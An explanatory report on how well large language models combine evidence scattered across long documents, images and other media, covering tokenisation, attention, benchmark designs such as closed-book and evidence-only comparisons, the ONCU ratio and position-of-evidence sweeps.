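# How well AI models combine evidence spread across long contexts, documents and media

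## What it means to combine evidence, and how a model reads a long or mixed input

Evidence integration means deriving an answer that requires combining two or more separate pieces of an input. This report examines how well large language models do it. These models are programs that read a sequence of text (and, in most current models, images) and write a continuation. People now give them whole contracts, case files and years of correspondence, and ask questions that no single passage answers. Researchers have built many tests of this ability, and the results depend a good deal on what each test requires.

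A reviewer at a manufacturing firm wants to know whether a supplier broke a contract to deliver 200 pumps. She gives a model the whole file. Page 12 of the contract, a forty-page PDF, requires delivery by 1 March. The contract allows changes by email, and an email dated 20 February moves the deadline to 15 March, provided the pumps arrive in sealed crates. A table in the warehouse log gives the delivery date as 12 March. A photograph from the loading bay shows the pumps loose on open pallets.

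The supplier did break the contract. Based on the clause and the table alone, the delivery is eleven days late. The email extends the deadline, which would make the delivery three days early. But the photograph shows that the extension does not apply, so the old deadline stands and the delivery is late. A model that overlooked both the email and the photograph would also answer "yes", so the reviewer could not tell from that word alone whether the model had used them.

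### Four things the model must do

1. Find each piece: the clause among forty pages, the email among however many others, the right row of the log, the photograph.
2. Read it correctly. The date is 12 March and not the date in the row below, and the pallets are open.
3. Notice that the pieces bear on each other. The email may never mention page 12, and the photograph has no words in it at all.
4. Derive the answer, which here means settling whether the condition held, which deadline applies and whether the delivery met it.

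Evidence integration means noticing the connection between pieces of evidence and deriving the answer from them. It depends on finding and reading those pieces, and a model that fails at either has nothing to integrate. The line between reading and integration is partly a convention. Reading a table cell involves joining a row label to a column heading, but it counts as reading because both are in the same piece of the input. "Noticing" is a figure of speech. A test can observe whether the answer changes as it should when a piece of evidence changes. For example, if a photograph of sealed crates is swapped in, the answer should change from "yes" to "no".

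Researchers divide the process in slightly different ways. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) lists five ways a model can fail: it may miss the evidence, select only part of it, select distractors (material that resembles the evidence but does not bear on the answer), combine passages incompletely, or turn correctly identified evidence into the wrong form of answer. Most of these failures concern finding the evidence. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test built on professional documents of up to thousands of pages, also requires models to recognise when the documents do not support any answer, as is the case for 218 of its 1,519 questions. If the warehouse log had no entry for the pumps, for example, the model should tell the reviewer that the file does not answer the question.

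Measurements also show that models can know facts without being able to combine them. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested 15 open models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, on questions that chain several facts together, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. When the facts were in the prompt, the models correctly answered at least 94% of questions that chained up to three facts. When they had to rely on what they had learned in training, they correctly answered 37–64% of questions with two facts and at most 12% with four or more, although they knew every fact involved. The supplier question is easier in this respect because everything it needs is in the file. It is hard because the file is long and its contents are mixed, which matters because of how a model takes in its input.

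### From pages, pictures and sound to tokens

Software cuts pages and pictures into tokens before a model processes them. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. Google estimates that a token in its Gemini models is about four characters, and that 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers. Its layers revise these lists one after another, and the last layer predicts the next token. The model writes by repeating this process, adding each new token to the input before predicting the next.

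Images become tokens as well. Anthropic's *Vision* guide says that Claude models use one token for every block of 28 by 28 pixels, so a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 1,296 tokens. Each model also has a maximum image size, and the software normally shrinks anything larger. Recent Claude models receive a photograph of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels at 2,576 by 1,449, while older ones receive it at 1,456 by 819, about a seventh of the original pixels. Anthropic warns that shrinking can make text less legible. If the reviewer's question had depended on a small label on the pallets, the model might have failed because it couldn't read the label, even if it could combine the evidence correctly.

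According to Anthropic's *PDF support* page, the system turns every page of a PDF into an image, extracts the text, and gives the model both. The text typically takes up 1,500 to 3,000 tokens a page. The text of the forty-page contract would therefore take up 60,000 to 120,000 tokens, not counting the page images, and the clause on page 12 is a few dozen of them.

The number of tokens in audio and video depends on their length. Google converts audio at 32 tokens a second, so an hour-long phone call becomes about 115,000 tokens. High-resolution video takes around 300 tokens a second, or 1.08 million for an hour-long lecture. By default, the model receives one frame of video per second, so it misses anything visible only between frames. Each kind of input (text, image, audio, video) is called a modality. After conversion, the tokens from all modalities form one sequence, which puts a photograph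 and a clause of text in the same format but doesn't guarantee that the model will relate them.

### Attention, and the order of things

Models relate tokens to each other mainly through attention, which is a weighted look-up. For each token, the model computes a query, a list of numbers that works roughly like a search request. It compares the query with the keys of that token and every earlier one. A key is another list of numbers, which works like a label. Better matches get larger weights, and the weights always add up to one. The model then multiplies each of those tokens' values, a third list of numbers, by the matching weight and adds up the results. The sum feeds into the current token's own list of numbers. Each layer runs many such look-ups in parallel. When the model processes "new deadline" in the email, some look-ups may put most of their weight on "1 March" in the clause, and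 the numbers for "deadline" then carry information from both.

Some models use attention and also keep a compressed running summary of earlier input. Liu and Liu (2026) experimented with one in *Reading Is Not Using*. In such a model, an early passage can influence the answer through attention or through the summary.

A token cannot look up the tokens that come after it. A rule called the causal mask sets their weight to zero, because a model that learns by predicting the next token would learn nothing if it could look that token up. If the contract comes before the email in the supplier file, the model can process the email using the clause, but it has already processed the clause without the email and does not go back to revise it. The model therefore has to connect the two later, at the email, at the question if that comes last, or in the text it writes. Many current models write out their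 working before they answer. A sentence such as "the extension depended on sealed crates" then adds nearby tokens that later look-ups can use.

Without information about position, the match between a query and a key would be the same wherever the two tokens stood, and a model would have trouble telling "the email replaces the clause" from "the clause replaces the email". Positional encoding supplies this information by including each token's place in the sequence in the numbers the model processes. In rotary position embedding, a common method, the model rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so their match depends on how far apart the tokens are. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) credits this method with helping developers extend inputs to up to millions of tokens.

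### Retrieval and benchmark scores

Every model has a context window, the most input it can take at once, counted in tokens. A firm's whole archive will usually exceed it, and even when the material fits, there may be reasons to send less. The usual way to do this is retrieval, in which a search selects passages from the collection for the model to read. *ReContext* (2026) presents retrieval and compression, which prunes the input, as responses to models' uneven use of long prompts. The risk for the reviewer is that the search misses relevant evidence. A search for "delivery deadline" would probably find page 12 and the email but might miss the photograph. The model would then reasonably conclude, from the material it received, that the delivery was on time.

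Most evidence on how well models combine information from long or mixed inputs comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with reference answers and a marking rule. The score is usually the average mark, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the marking rule. *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford comparison of ten models by Mai and Attia, used five tasks with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. One task mixes the passages needed to answer a multi-step question with distractors, and a program checks the answer against a reference string. Another asks for a summary of a novel's plot, and a program measures how much of its wording overlaps, in order, with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words would score badly. Mai and Attia also sampled only 100 inputs for each task, so a score of 80% has a margin of about eight points either way from chance alone.

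### What the size of the window leaves out

Leading models now have context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that figure for all four of its latest Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 1,050,000, of which the input may fill at most 922,000. A million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 words of English, so the supplier file would easily fit. But the figure is only a limit on what the software accepts. Anthropic's *Context windows* page warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows. The position of evidence can also matter. In the well-known "lost in the middle" effect, models use evidence in the middle of the input less than evidence at either end. Performance also depends heavily on the kind of task. On *LongBench Pro* (2026), most models did very well at finding stated information, with an average score above 80, but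 the average for combining information scattered across the input was 57.72.

Two questions about the same file can therefore differ greatly in what they require. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) measured three properties of a question. Evidence scope is the share of the input that the answer needs, evidence dispersion is how widely the needed pieces are scattered, and reasoning depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. To say which of two films came out first, a model looks up two years, which it can do in parallel, and then compares them, so the depth is two. The supplier question has a depth of four by the same count, because the model must look up the email's condition and the state of the pumps, decide whether the condition held, decide which deadline applies, and compare that deadline with the delivery date.

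Across 6,550 questions and four models, each of the three properties was associated with lower scores among inputs of equal length. The differences were modest. Scores were 1.6 percentage points lower at the 75th percentile of reasoning depth than at the 25th, and 1.66 points lower for the same increase in length. These associations may not be causal, but they suggest that a buyer who compares two models by their context windows is considering one of several difficulties of similar size.

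### Who needs to know

This matters most to people who act on a model's reading of material they have not read themselves, such as the reviewer, an investor who asks for a verdict on a company's annual filing, or someone who oversees an AI system through another model's summary of its logs. They tend to judge the model by whether it found things, because that is mostly what they can see.

Liu and Liu tested whether facts that a model can retrieve from a long document also affect its advice. They inserted a paragraph about a specific risk into the filings of twelve American companies and measured how much it changed the probability that a model would advise selling, compared with neutral paragraphs of the same length. In a filing of 2,000 tokens, the risk paragraph raised that probability by 3.2 percentage points. As they padded the filing with unrelated text, the effect became indistinguishable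 from noise somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens and remained so up to 128,000. At that length, the model could still state the paragraph's facts for all twelve companies when asked. A larger model kept an effect of 3.4 points at full length, so the problem does start at longer lengths in better models. But a reviewer who sees page 12 quoted word for word still knows only that the model found the clause, not whether the photograph affected the answer.

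## Telling a failure to find evidence from a failure to combine it

Suppose the model tells the reviewer that the supplier kept to the contract. It may have overlooked the photograph of the open pallets, or it may have found all four pieces of evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The remedy depends on which happened, because a shorter file might help the model notice the photograph but would help less if it had already found all the evidence. One wrong answer doesn't reveal the cause, so researchers narrow it down by running many questions several times and changing only the evidence the model receives.

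### The same questions under four conditions

Researchers ask the model the same question with different parts of the input: none of it (closed-book), only the pieces the answer needs (evidence-only), each of those pieces alone, and the full input. The model, the wording of the question and the marking rule have to stay the same throughout, because changing any of them could also change the score.

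| Comparison | What the difference shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-only minus closed-book | How much the evidence helps when nothing surrounds it | Whether the answer needs every piece |
| Evidence-only minus the best single piece | How much the answer depends on having more than one piece | Whether two of four pieces would do |
| Full input minus closed-book | How much the model gains from the input | How much it could have gained |
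| Evidence-only minus full input | How much the model loses when the evidence sits in a long input | Whether it failed to find the evidence or failed to use it |

If a model gets 90% of the questions right in the evidence-only condition, the other 10% aren't search failures, because the model had nothing to search through. Unless the reference answers are wrong, it failed to read the evidence or to derive the answer.

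People usually want to explain the drop in performance between evidence-only and full input, which could come from a failure to find the evidence or a failure to combine it. Researchers can narrow it down by asking about each piece of evidence directly while the full input is in place, for example how the pumps in the photograph were packed. If the model answers all of these questions correctly but gets the main question wrong, it is less likely that it simply failed to find the evidence.

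Testing each piece alone can wrongly suggest that a question requires combining all of them. No single piece of the supplier file settles whether the supplier broke the contract, but the clause and the warehouse log together are enough to give the correct "yes". A tester would notice this only by leaving out one piece at a time and finding that the answer is still "yes" without the email. Asking which deadline applied, and why, would be a better test.

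*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group and M-A-P, applies a similar design to questions from recent theoretical science. Twelve models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, got either the question alone, the question with a list of the theorems and formulas it needs, the question with the relevant documents, or the question with those documents plus distractors. The drop in performance from the list to the documents shows how much worse models do when they have to extract the ideas from running text, and the further drop with distractors shows the effect of noise. Some models did worse with the full set of documents than with no documents at all. Others named the right theorem but failed to apply it as a procedure, which a test that checked only whether they found the theorem would miss.

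Two features of that study limit what we can conclude from the drops. The annotators kept only questions that a model failed three times without the list and got right at least once, but not always, with it, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on typical questions. The evaluation software also removed the middle of any text longer than 30,000 characters by default, so some apparent failures to find evidence may have occurred because the software had deleted it.

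### Questions that one passage can answer

The controls became necessary because early test questions often didn't require what their designers intended. HotpotQA, a question set from 2018, consists mostly of questions that people wrote to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. Researchers call such questions multi-hop, where a hop is a step from one fact to the next. In the standard version, the model gets the two needed paragraphs and eight distractors.

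One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that people used to call it the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without using the paragraph about the reserve.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, measured how common this was. They built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine evidence from different paragraphs. It scored 67 on F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the words of an answer overlap with the reference answer. The best models on the public ranking scored about 70 at the time. Graduate students still scored 82 when one of the two needed paragraphs was hidden, compared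 with 87 for others who saw all ten paragraphs. The researchers also examined 100 questions of the reserve-and-bonobo type by hand and found that only 27 required more than one hop.

Better distractors had a limited effect. When Min and colleagues chose paragraphs that fooled their model, its score fell from 67 to 47, but it recovered to 60 after they retrained it on these distractors. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019) also reports that models could answer by matching a question's words to a sentence. Their scores dropped significantly when the researchers added documents in which the same matching led to a wrong answer.

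MuSiQue, a stricter dataset from 2022, chains single-step questions together so that each step needs the answer to an earlier one, and it excludes chains in which a model could skip a step. This reduces shortcuts within the passages, but a model may still have learned the facts in training, so the closed-book condition is still necessary.

### When the model can recite the evidence

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to make the evidence so easy to find that wrong answers could not be blamed on failing to find it. They took short problems, put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. In separate runs, they told the model to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted only exact copies as successes.

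These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, before and after they added 30,000 tokens:

| Task | Correct answers | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three of fifty listed numbers | 96% → 11% | 100% → 83% |
| School mathematics | 88% → 76% | 99% → 89% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 63% → 39% | 97% → 97% |
| Writing code | 57% → 10% | 100% → 89% |

The multiple-choice result is the clearest. The model copied the evidence as reliably as before, but its accuracy fell 24 points, to not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Du and colleagues report losses of 13.9% to 85% across their experiments.

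They then tried to rule out distraction. When they replaced the essays with blank spaces, accuracy at full length still fell by at least 7 points in both open models they tested. When they masked the filler so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, accuracy at full length fell by 8 to 50 points. Masking leaves the evidence far from the question. In another experiment, they put the evidence right before the question, with the blank spaces ahead of both, and accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points. No experiment removed both the distance and the filler, so the losses attributed to "length alone" may have more than one cause.

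The result is much weaker for the larger commercial models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost nothing on the addition task and between 1 and 7 points on the others, while Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on school mathematics. A Claude model fell from 82% to about 15% on the multiple-choice questions. That is well below chance, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer, and this need not be a failure of reasoning. Du and colleagues did not measure copying in the commercial models, which sometimes refused to do it, so the evidence of perfect retrieval comes from two small models.

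Another limit of the copying test is that it only shows a model can locate the evidence when told to. The wrong answers come from other runs, in which the model may not have located it. The masking experiment is better evidence because the model had nothing else to attend to. The evidence was always one block, so the study mostly tests how well models use evidence at a distance. Adding three of fifty numbers comes closest to combining separate pieces, and it produced the largest loss.

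### ONCU, a measure of how much of the benefit survives

A raw score on a long input mixes up what the model already knew, what the evidence made possible and what the model lost along the way. Xia separates these with a ratio called ONCU, for Oracle-Reference Normalized Context Utilization ("oracle" being the usual name for runs in which the tester supplies the right evidence):

ONCU = (S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

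S_no is the closed-book score, S_oracle is the evidence-only score, and S_c is the score in the condition under test, such as full input or passages selected by search. A ratio near 1 means that the model kept nearly all the benefit of the evidence, and a ratio near 0 means that the input added almost nothing. If S_oracle is no higher than S_no, there is no benefit to recover, and Xia treats the ratio as invalid. The published averages exclude these groups of questions and count ratios below 0 as 0 and ratios above 1 as 1.

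Xia tested models including Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma3-12B, both open, on 500 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop set. With the full input, their F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were almost the same, at 0.549 for Qwen and 0.537 for Gemma. But without any evidence, Qwen scored 0.186 and Gemma 0.314, and both reached nearly 0.78 when given only the evidence. For Qwen, the formula gives (0.549 − 0.186) / (0.774 − 0.186), or 0.62. For Gemma, it gives 0.48. The full-input scores alone do not show that Gemma gained less from the documents.

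The published ONCU values, 0.61 and 0.37, differ from this arithmetic because Xia computes the ratio within groups of similar questions and then averages the valid groups. That choice affects Gemma's result considerably, so the underlying scores are worth checking too. A model can also score higher with the full input than with the evidence alone, because the surrounding text may contain a useful definition or an alias. In that case, the ratio before adjustment exceeds 1.

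On 200 HotpotQA questions, the ratio was invalid in 9 or 10 of 38 groups, depending on the model. All of these groups contained comparison questions, such as which of two people was born first, and the models scored about 0.7 or higher on them without evidence. The problem that Min and colleagues found in 2019 therefore still affects results in 2026, although the closed-book condition now reveals it.

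ONCU measures what share of the benefit disappeared, but not whether the model failed to find the evidence or to combine it. Xia also had a program label each failure in the 2WikiMultiHopQA runs by comparing the passages the model cited with those it needed. With the full input, the three main models failed to locate the evidence in 1–10% of cases and failed to integrate it in 27–43%. When a simple search had selected the passages, failures to locate the evidence rose to 41–44%. These labels are only a rough guide, because they agreed poorly with human judgements.

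Xia's artificial test documents produced a more dramatic result, which should be read with caution. As the input grew from 8,000 to 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, average full-input ONCU in the three models fell from about 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15. The score would also halve with each doubling of length if only the last 5,000 tokens or so reached the model. This is an inference from the numbers, since Xia set the window to 32,768 tokens and attributes the fall to length and position. A tester can easily check by logging how many tokens the model received before concluding that it ignored any of them.

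### Searching, and reading up to a million characters

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) uses "retrieval" to mean search before reading, whereas Du and colleagues use it to mean locating evidence inside the input, so the two papers' conclusions look opposite.

Banerjee and colleagues used questions that each require two to four facts from news articles. For each question, they searched a collection of 609 articles and retrieved ten chunks of text. The chunks contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. Three models then answered 50 of the questions, either from the ten chunks or from a file of about 58,000 tokens that contained every needed article and 20 others. GPT-5 got 60% right from the chunks and 86% from the file, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 48% and 82%, and Gemini 3 Flash got 44% and 78%.

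As Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge, that comparison favours the file, because the search had to cover the whole collection while the file was certain to contain the right articles. Their figures are also consistent with the model having trouble reading the text it was given. When the search returned 200 chunks, it included all the needed facts for 90% of the 50 questions, yet Gemini 3 Flash got only 66% right. Missing facts can explain at most 10 of the 34 percentage points it lost.

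To test reading alone, they planted a sentence in long stretches of book text, for instance one saying that a character is vegan. A one-hop question asks who cannot eat fish-based meals. The two-hop version asks who cannot eat brandade, which is a dish of salt cod. With instructions to give only the answer, the models scored as follows at 10,000 and 1,000,000 characters:

| Model | One-hop | Two-hop |
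|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% → 88% | 100% → 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% → 100% | 69% → 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% → 100% | 100% → 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% → 50% | 63% → 25% |

Each figure rests on 16 cases, so one case changes it by about 6 points. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's drop on two-hop questions is far too large to be due to chance, and its score on one-hop questions didn't drop. Gemini 3 Flash's errors can't be due to length, because it made more of them on the short input.

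The input contains only one piece of evidence, and the extra hop is a fact about food that the model learned in training, so the difference between the columns doesn't show how hard it is to combine evidence from the input. The two-hop question may also make the sentence harder to find, because "brandade" is a weaker clue than "fish" to a sentence about a vegan.

Another of their experiments does require two pieces of the input. One planted line names the company that launched a product, another gives the city where that company is based, and the model must name the product launched by a company in that city. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of questions correctly at every length up to a million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The surrounding lines were unrelated facts that were easy to tell apart from the planted ones. Joining two plain statements across a long input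 is therefore not hard in itself for strong models, but this is little evidence of how well they handle conditions, exceptions and photographs.

### Whether the studies conflict

These two studies mostly measure different things. Banerjee and colleagues show that a search often misses part of the evidence, and that this hurts performance more than giving a recent model a longer file to read. Du and colleagues show that two small models from 2024 get worse at using evidence known to be in the input. These findings can both be true, and Xia's results on 2WikiMultiHopQA are consistent with both. Xia's models did worst when a search chose the passages, better with the full input, and best with only the evidence.

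Differences between tasks explain more of the apparent conflict. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests of one small model, Qwen3-8B, at several context lengths. The model found a single fact in a fixed position without error up to 28,000 tokens, but its accuracy at following a variable through six steps fell to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. A study using only the first task would have shown no harm from length.

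Tests of memory systems, which let a model draw on records of earlier conversations, give some support to the view that finding evidence is not enough. In *RECON* (2026), systems got about four in five questions wrong even when their search had returned all the needed entries. Models with every entry in the input scored 14.8% on average, against 54.2% for a system that also received a map of how the entries depend on each other. That map does some of the combining for the model, so the 39-point gap doesn't measure reading alone. In *MemTrace* (2026), a model given the needed evidence directly got 80–85% of the hard questions right, while the ordinary systems got at most 34%. Those systems most often failed by not using evidence that a simple search could reach. However, a search counted as reaching the evidence if it found the right conversation, so a system might still have missed the relevant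 sentence within it.

Longer inputs also seem to lower accuracy when the number of reasoning steps stays the same. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) first found almost no separate effect of the number of steps in a proof, but longer proofs had come with longer inputs. When it varied the two independently, increasing either one lowered accuracy by a comparable amount. Longer inputs may lower accuracy because models do less reasoning on them. *Reasoning Shift* (2026), which placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare before unrelated problems, reports that models write out shorter reasoning when context is added.

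The remaining dispute, which is narrower than the papers' titles suggest, is whether a model that can recite a piece of evidence has also found it while working on the question. *RecaLLM* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Models looked up a value in a long input, either directly or after solving a mathematics problem that told them which value to look up. They solved the mathematics about as well at every length, but were substantially worse at looking up the value afterwards than at looking it up directly. Finding evidence and reasoning may therefore interfere with each other, and some losses that look like bad reasoning could be failures to find evidence at a later step. Repeating the masking experiment on a current leading model, with several scattered pieces of evidence, would help settle how much length alone harms performance.

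### A worked example

Suppose each question in a set requires four pieces of evidence, and the model finds each piece 95% of the time when asked about it directly. If the finds are independent, the model finds all four pieces 81% of the time (0.95⁴). It answers 90% of the questions correctly when given only the evidence, so its expected score on the full input is 0.81 × 0.90, or 73%. Its observed score is 60%, so 13 points remain unexplained.

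Those 13 points could be a failure to combine evidence in a long input, but the figure assumes that the model misses each piece of evidence independently and answers wrongly whenever it misses one. If the misses all fall on the same questions, the model finds all the evidence 95% of the time, the expected score rises to about 86%, and the unexplained gap doubles to about 26 points. If the misses never overlap, it finds all the evidence 80% of the time and the gap is 12 points. On yes-or-no questions, the model would guess correctly on about half of those with missing evidence, which raises the expected score to roughly 83%.

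Chance also affects these figures. With 100 questions, an observed 60% has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, and the 95% and 90% have errors of their own.

The most worrying assumption is that the model finds evidence as well during the task as when asked directly. If its rate per piece falls from 95% to 90% while it is also reasoning, it finds all four pieces only 66% of the time. Multiplying that by 0.90 gives 59%, which leaves no shortfall to explain. To attribute a failure to combining, a tester would have to measure how often the model finds the evidence in the runs that produced the answers, for example by checking which pieces appear in its written working. Telling the model to list its evidence first would make this easier, but it changes the task and may raise the score.

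## Testing whether the position of evidence matters

The email about sealed crates may come first in the reviewer's supplier file, or on page 300 between two invoices. If a model uses the email in one place and overlooks it in the other, her answer depends on how someone happened to assemble the file. A change in accuracy caused only by where the evidence appears is called a position effect. Measurements of this effect are mixed, although many handbooks and web pages describe it as a universal weakness of language models.

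### How a position sweep works

A tester measures the effect with a position sweep, in which only one thing changes between runs.

1. Collect questions that a single document answers. Run each one closed-book and evidence-only, to learn roughly the lowest and highest scores to expect.
2. Give each question a fixed set of distractors in a fixed order.
3. Put the answer document first and record whether the model answers correctly. Then move it to the next position and run the model again, leaving everything else as it was.
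4. Plot the share of correct answers against the position of the answer document.

A flat line means position makes no difference. A U-shaped line shows the "lost in the middle" effect. A line that rises steadily means the model does better with evidence near the end, where the question usually is.

In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) ran sweeps of this kind with ten positions and nine distractors, and checked the method on 200 questions. Moving a sham answer document gave the start an advantage of only 0.5 points. Reordering the distractors changed average accuracy by up to 2.3 points, so a tester who let their order vary between positions could mistake that change for a position effect.

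### How many questions it takes

Suppose a tester wants to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between two positions. Each question appears in both positions, so the only informative questions are those that the model gets right in one position and wrong in the other. If *c* is the share of such questions and *d* is the difference to detect, the number of questions needed is about

n = 7.85 × c / d²

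The 7.85 reflects the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The tester has to estimate the share *c* from a pilot. In the 200-question check by Behera and colleagues, accuracy was 11.5 points higher with the answer document first than in the middle, with a 95% interval from 5.5 to 17.5. The width of that interval implies that *c* was about 20%. The tester therefore needs 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.05², or about 630 questions. If *c* were 10%, about 310 would be enough.

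Using different questions at each position would require many more questions than using the same ones, because some of the difference between the groups would come from the questions themselves. To detect a difference between accuracies of 60% and 55%, the tester would need about 1,500 questions per position. In a paired test, which uses the same questions at each position, 100 questions would be enough to reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

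Many papers report the gap between a model's best and worst positions, which overstates the effect of position because chance alone makes some positions score higher than others. Suppose a test asks the same 500 questions with the evidence at each of five positions, and 10% of results differ at random between any two positions. The gap between the best and worst positions would average 2.3 points even if position had no effect.

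### The original sweeps

The effect got its name from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Liu, Lin and colleagues varied the position of the evidence in two tasks. The first task used 2,655 real Google queries, each answered by a Wikipedia paragraph. The model received that paragraph and 9, 19 or 29 distractors, the passages a search system ranked most relevant among those without the answer. An output counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

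With 20 documents, or about 3,000 tokens, four of the models scored as follows (in per cent):

| Model | Closed-book | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Evidence-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
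| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with the answer document in 10th or 15th place than with no documents at all. By the ONCU ratio from the previous section, it kept 61% of the benefit of the evidence when the document came first, but the ratio was negative when the document came tenth. The model was instructed to answer from the search results, which may have led it to base its answer on a distractor when it missed the right document, even if it could have answered correctly from its training.

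Even in 2023, the effect varied widely between the models in the table. The gap between best and worst positions was 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo but only about 4 for Claude-1.3. The presence of other documents hurt Claude-1.3 more than position did. Even with the evidence in the best position, it scored 16 points lower than when it was given only the evidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, still cites this study for a general drop of 15–20% when evidence is in the middle, which describes GPT-3.5-Turbo fairly well but not Claude-1.3 or MPT-30B.

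The second task used almost no natural language. The model received a list of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the identifier paired with a given one. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B did worst when the pair was in the middle. At 300 pairs, the worst-case accuracy was 45.6%. When Liu and colleagues put the requested identifier both before and after the list, the longer-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 100%. Repeating the question in this way barely changed how accuracy varied with position in the document task, so results from artificial look-ups may not carry over to real documents.

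Liu and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. The U-shaped accuracy curve remained when they used random documents as distractors, when they shuffled the distractors and told the model so, and when they removed ambiguous questions. GPT-4, tested on 500 questions, scored higher overall but still did worse when the relevant information was in the middle. Among the Llama-2 models, the smallest did better only when that information was near the end of the input, while the two larger ones produced the U-shaped curve.

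### Whether the shape depends on how full the window is

Later studies with longer inputs often did not find the U-shaped pattern. *HELMET* (2024), which tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models did best with evidence near the end and, in long inputs, often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start.

In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) proposed that the effect of position depends on how much of a model's context window the input fills. Six open models, with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, answered true-or-false questions about a short passage placed at the start, middle or end of unrelated text. When the input filled up to half of the window, accuracy was lowest for passages in the middle. When it filled more than half, accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below,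 while accuracy at the end held up, so the models did best with evidence nearest the end.

This would reconcile the early studies with the later ones, but some results don't fit. The 20-document inputs in *Lost in the Middle* filled about 70% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's window and less than 20% of the window of its extended version. The two models' curves were almost identical, with a strong advantage for evidence at the start. If the share of the window filled determined the shape, the curves should have differed, and the start should have lost its advantage in the fuller window. OpenAI may have trained the two versions in much the same way, and the shape may depend on the length of input a model saw in training rather than the limit its developer advertises.

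Veseli and colleagues also paired each question that required inference with one about a fact stated in the passage. Accuracy was about 10 points lower on the inference questions, but it changed with position in a similar way for both types. When a model answered the factual question correctly, its accuracy on the inference question depended much less on position, and for some models hardly at all. They conclude that position affects reasoning largely because it affects whether models find the evidence. This is plausible for their task, although a model could guess the factual answer correctly. All the facts were together in one passage, so the result may not apply to evidence spread across several places.

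### One model can have several curves

*Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?* (Zehle and Aßenmacher, 2026) repeated the document task on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B, which both have windows of 128,000 tokens. It used 20, 50 and 100 passages, and ran 500 questions three times with different samples. With 100 passages, or about 16,000 tokens, Llama scored 27% when the answer passage came first, 33% in the middle and 45% at the end. Qwen scored 57%, 53% and 57% in the same positions. This input filled about an eighth of each model's window. The account based on fullness predicts a U-shaped pattern at that level, but only Qwen's scores followed one. With 20 passages, Llama's scores all lay between 45% and 50%, so a test using only short inputs would have missed most of its weakness.

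Zehle and Aßenmacher then changed the position numbers used in rotary encoding, without retraining the models. Their most successful method adds 10,000 to the position of every token in the second half of the passages. This leaves no passage with a position number near the middle of the range but keeps the passages in the same order. Llama's scores rose to between 50% and 52% at every position, which nearly removed the effect of position, but Qwen's curve hardly changed. A second method made the U deeper in Qwen, and a third gave both models a strong preference for the end. Position numbering clearly matters, but no single correction worked for both models.

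The layout of the prompt can matter about as much as the model. In one small Transformer (a model that relies on attention throughout), Behera and colleagues found that changing the prompt template cut the advantage of putting evidence at the start from 7 points to 0.5. A model that relies on a running summary instead of attention showed no such advantage at first, but showed a 10-point advantage when they put the question before the documents as well as after them. A published curve of performance by position therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and a firm that uses its own template would have to test the positions itself.

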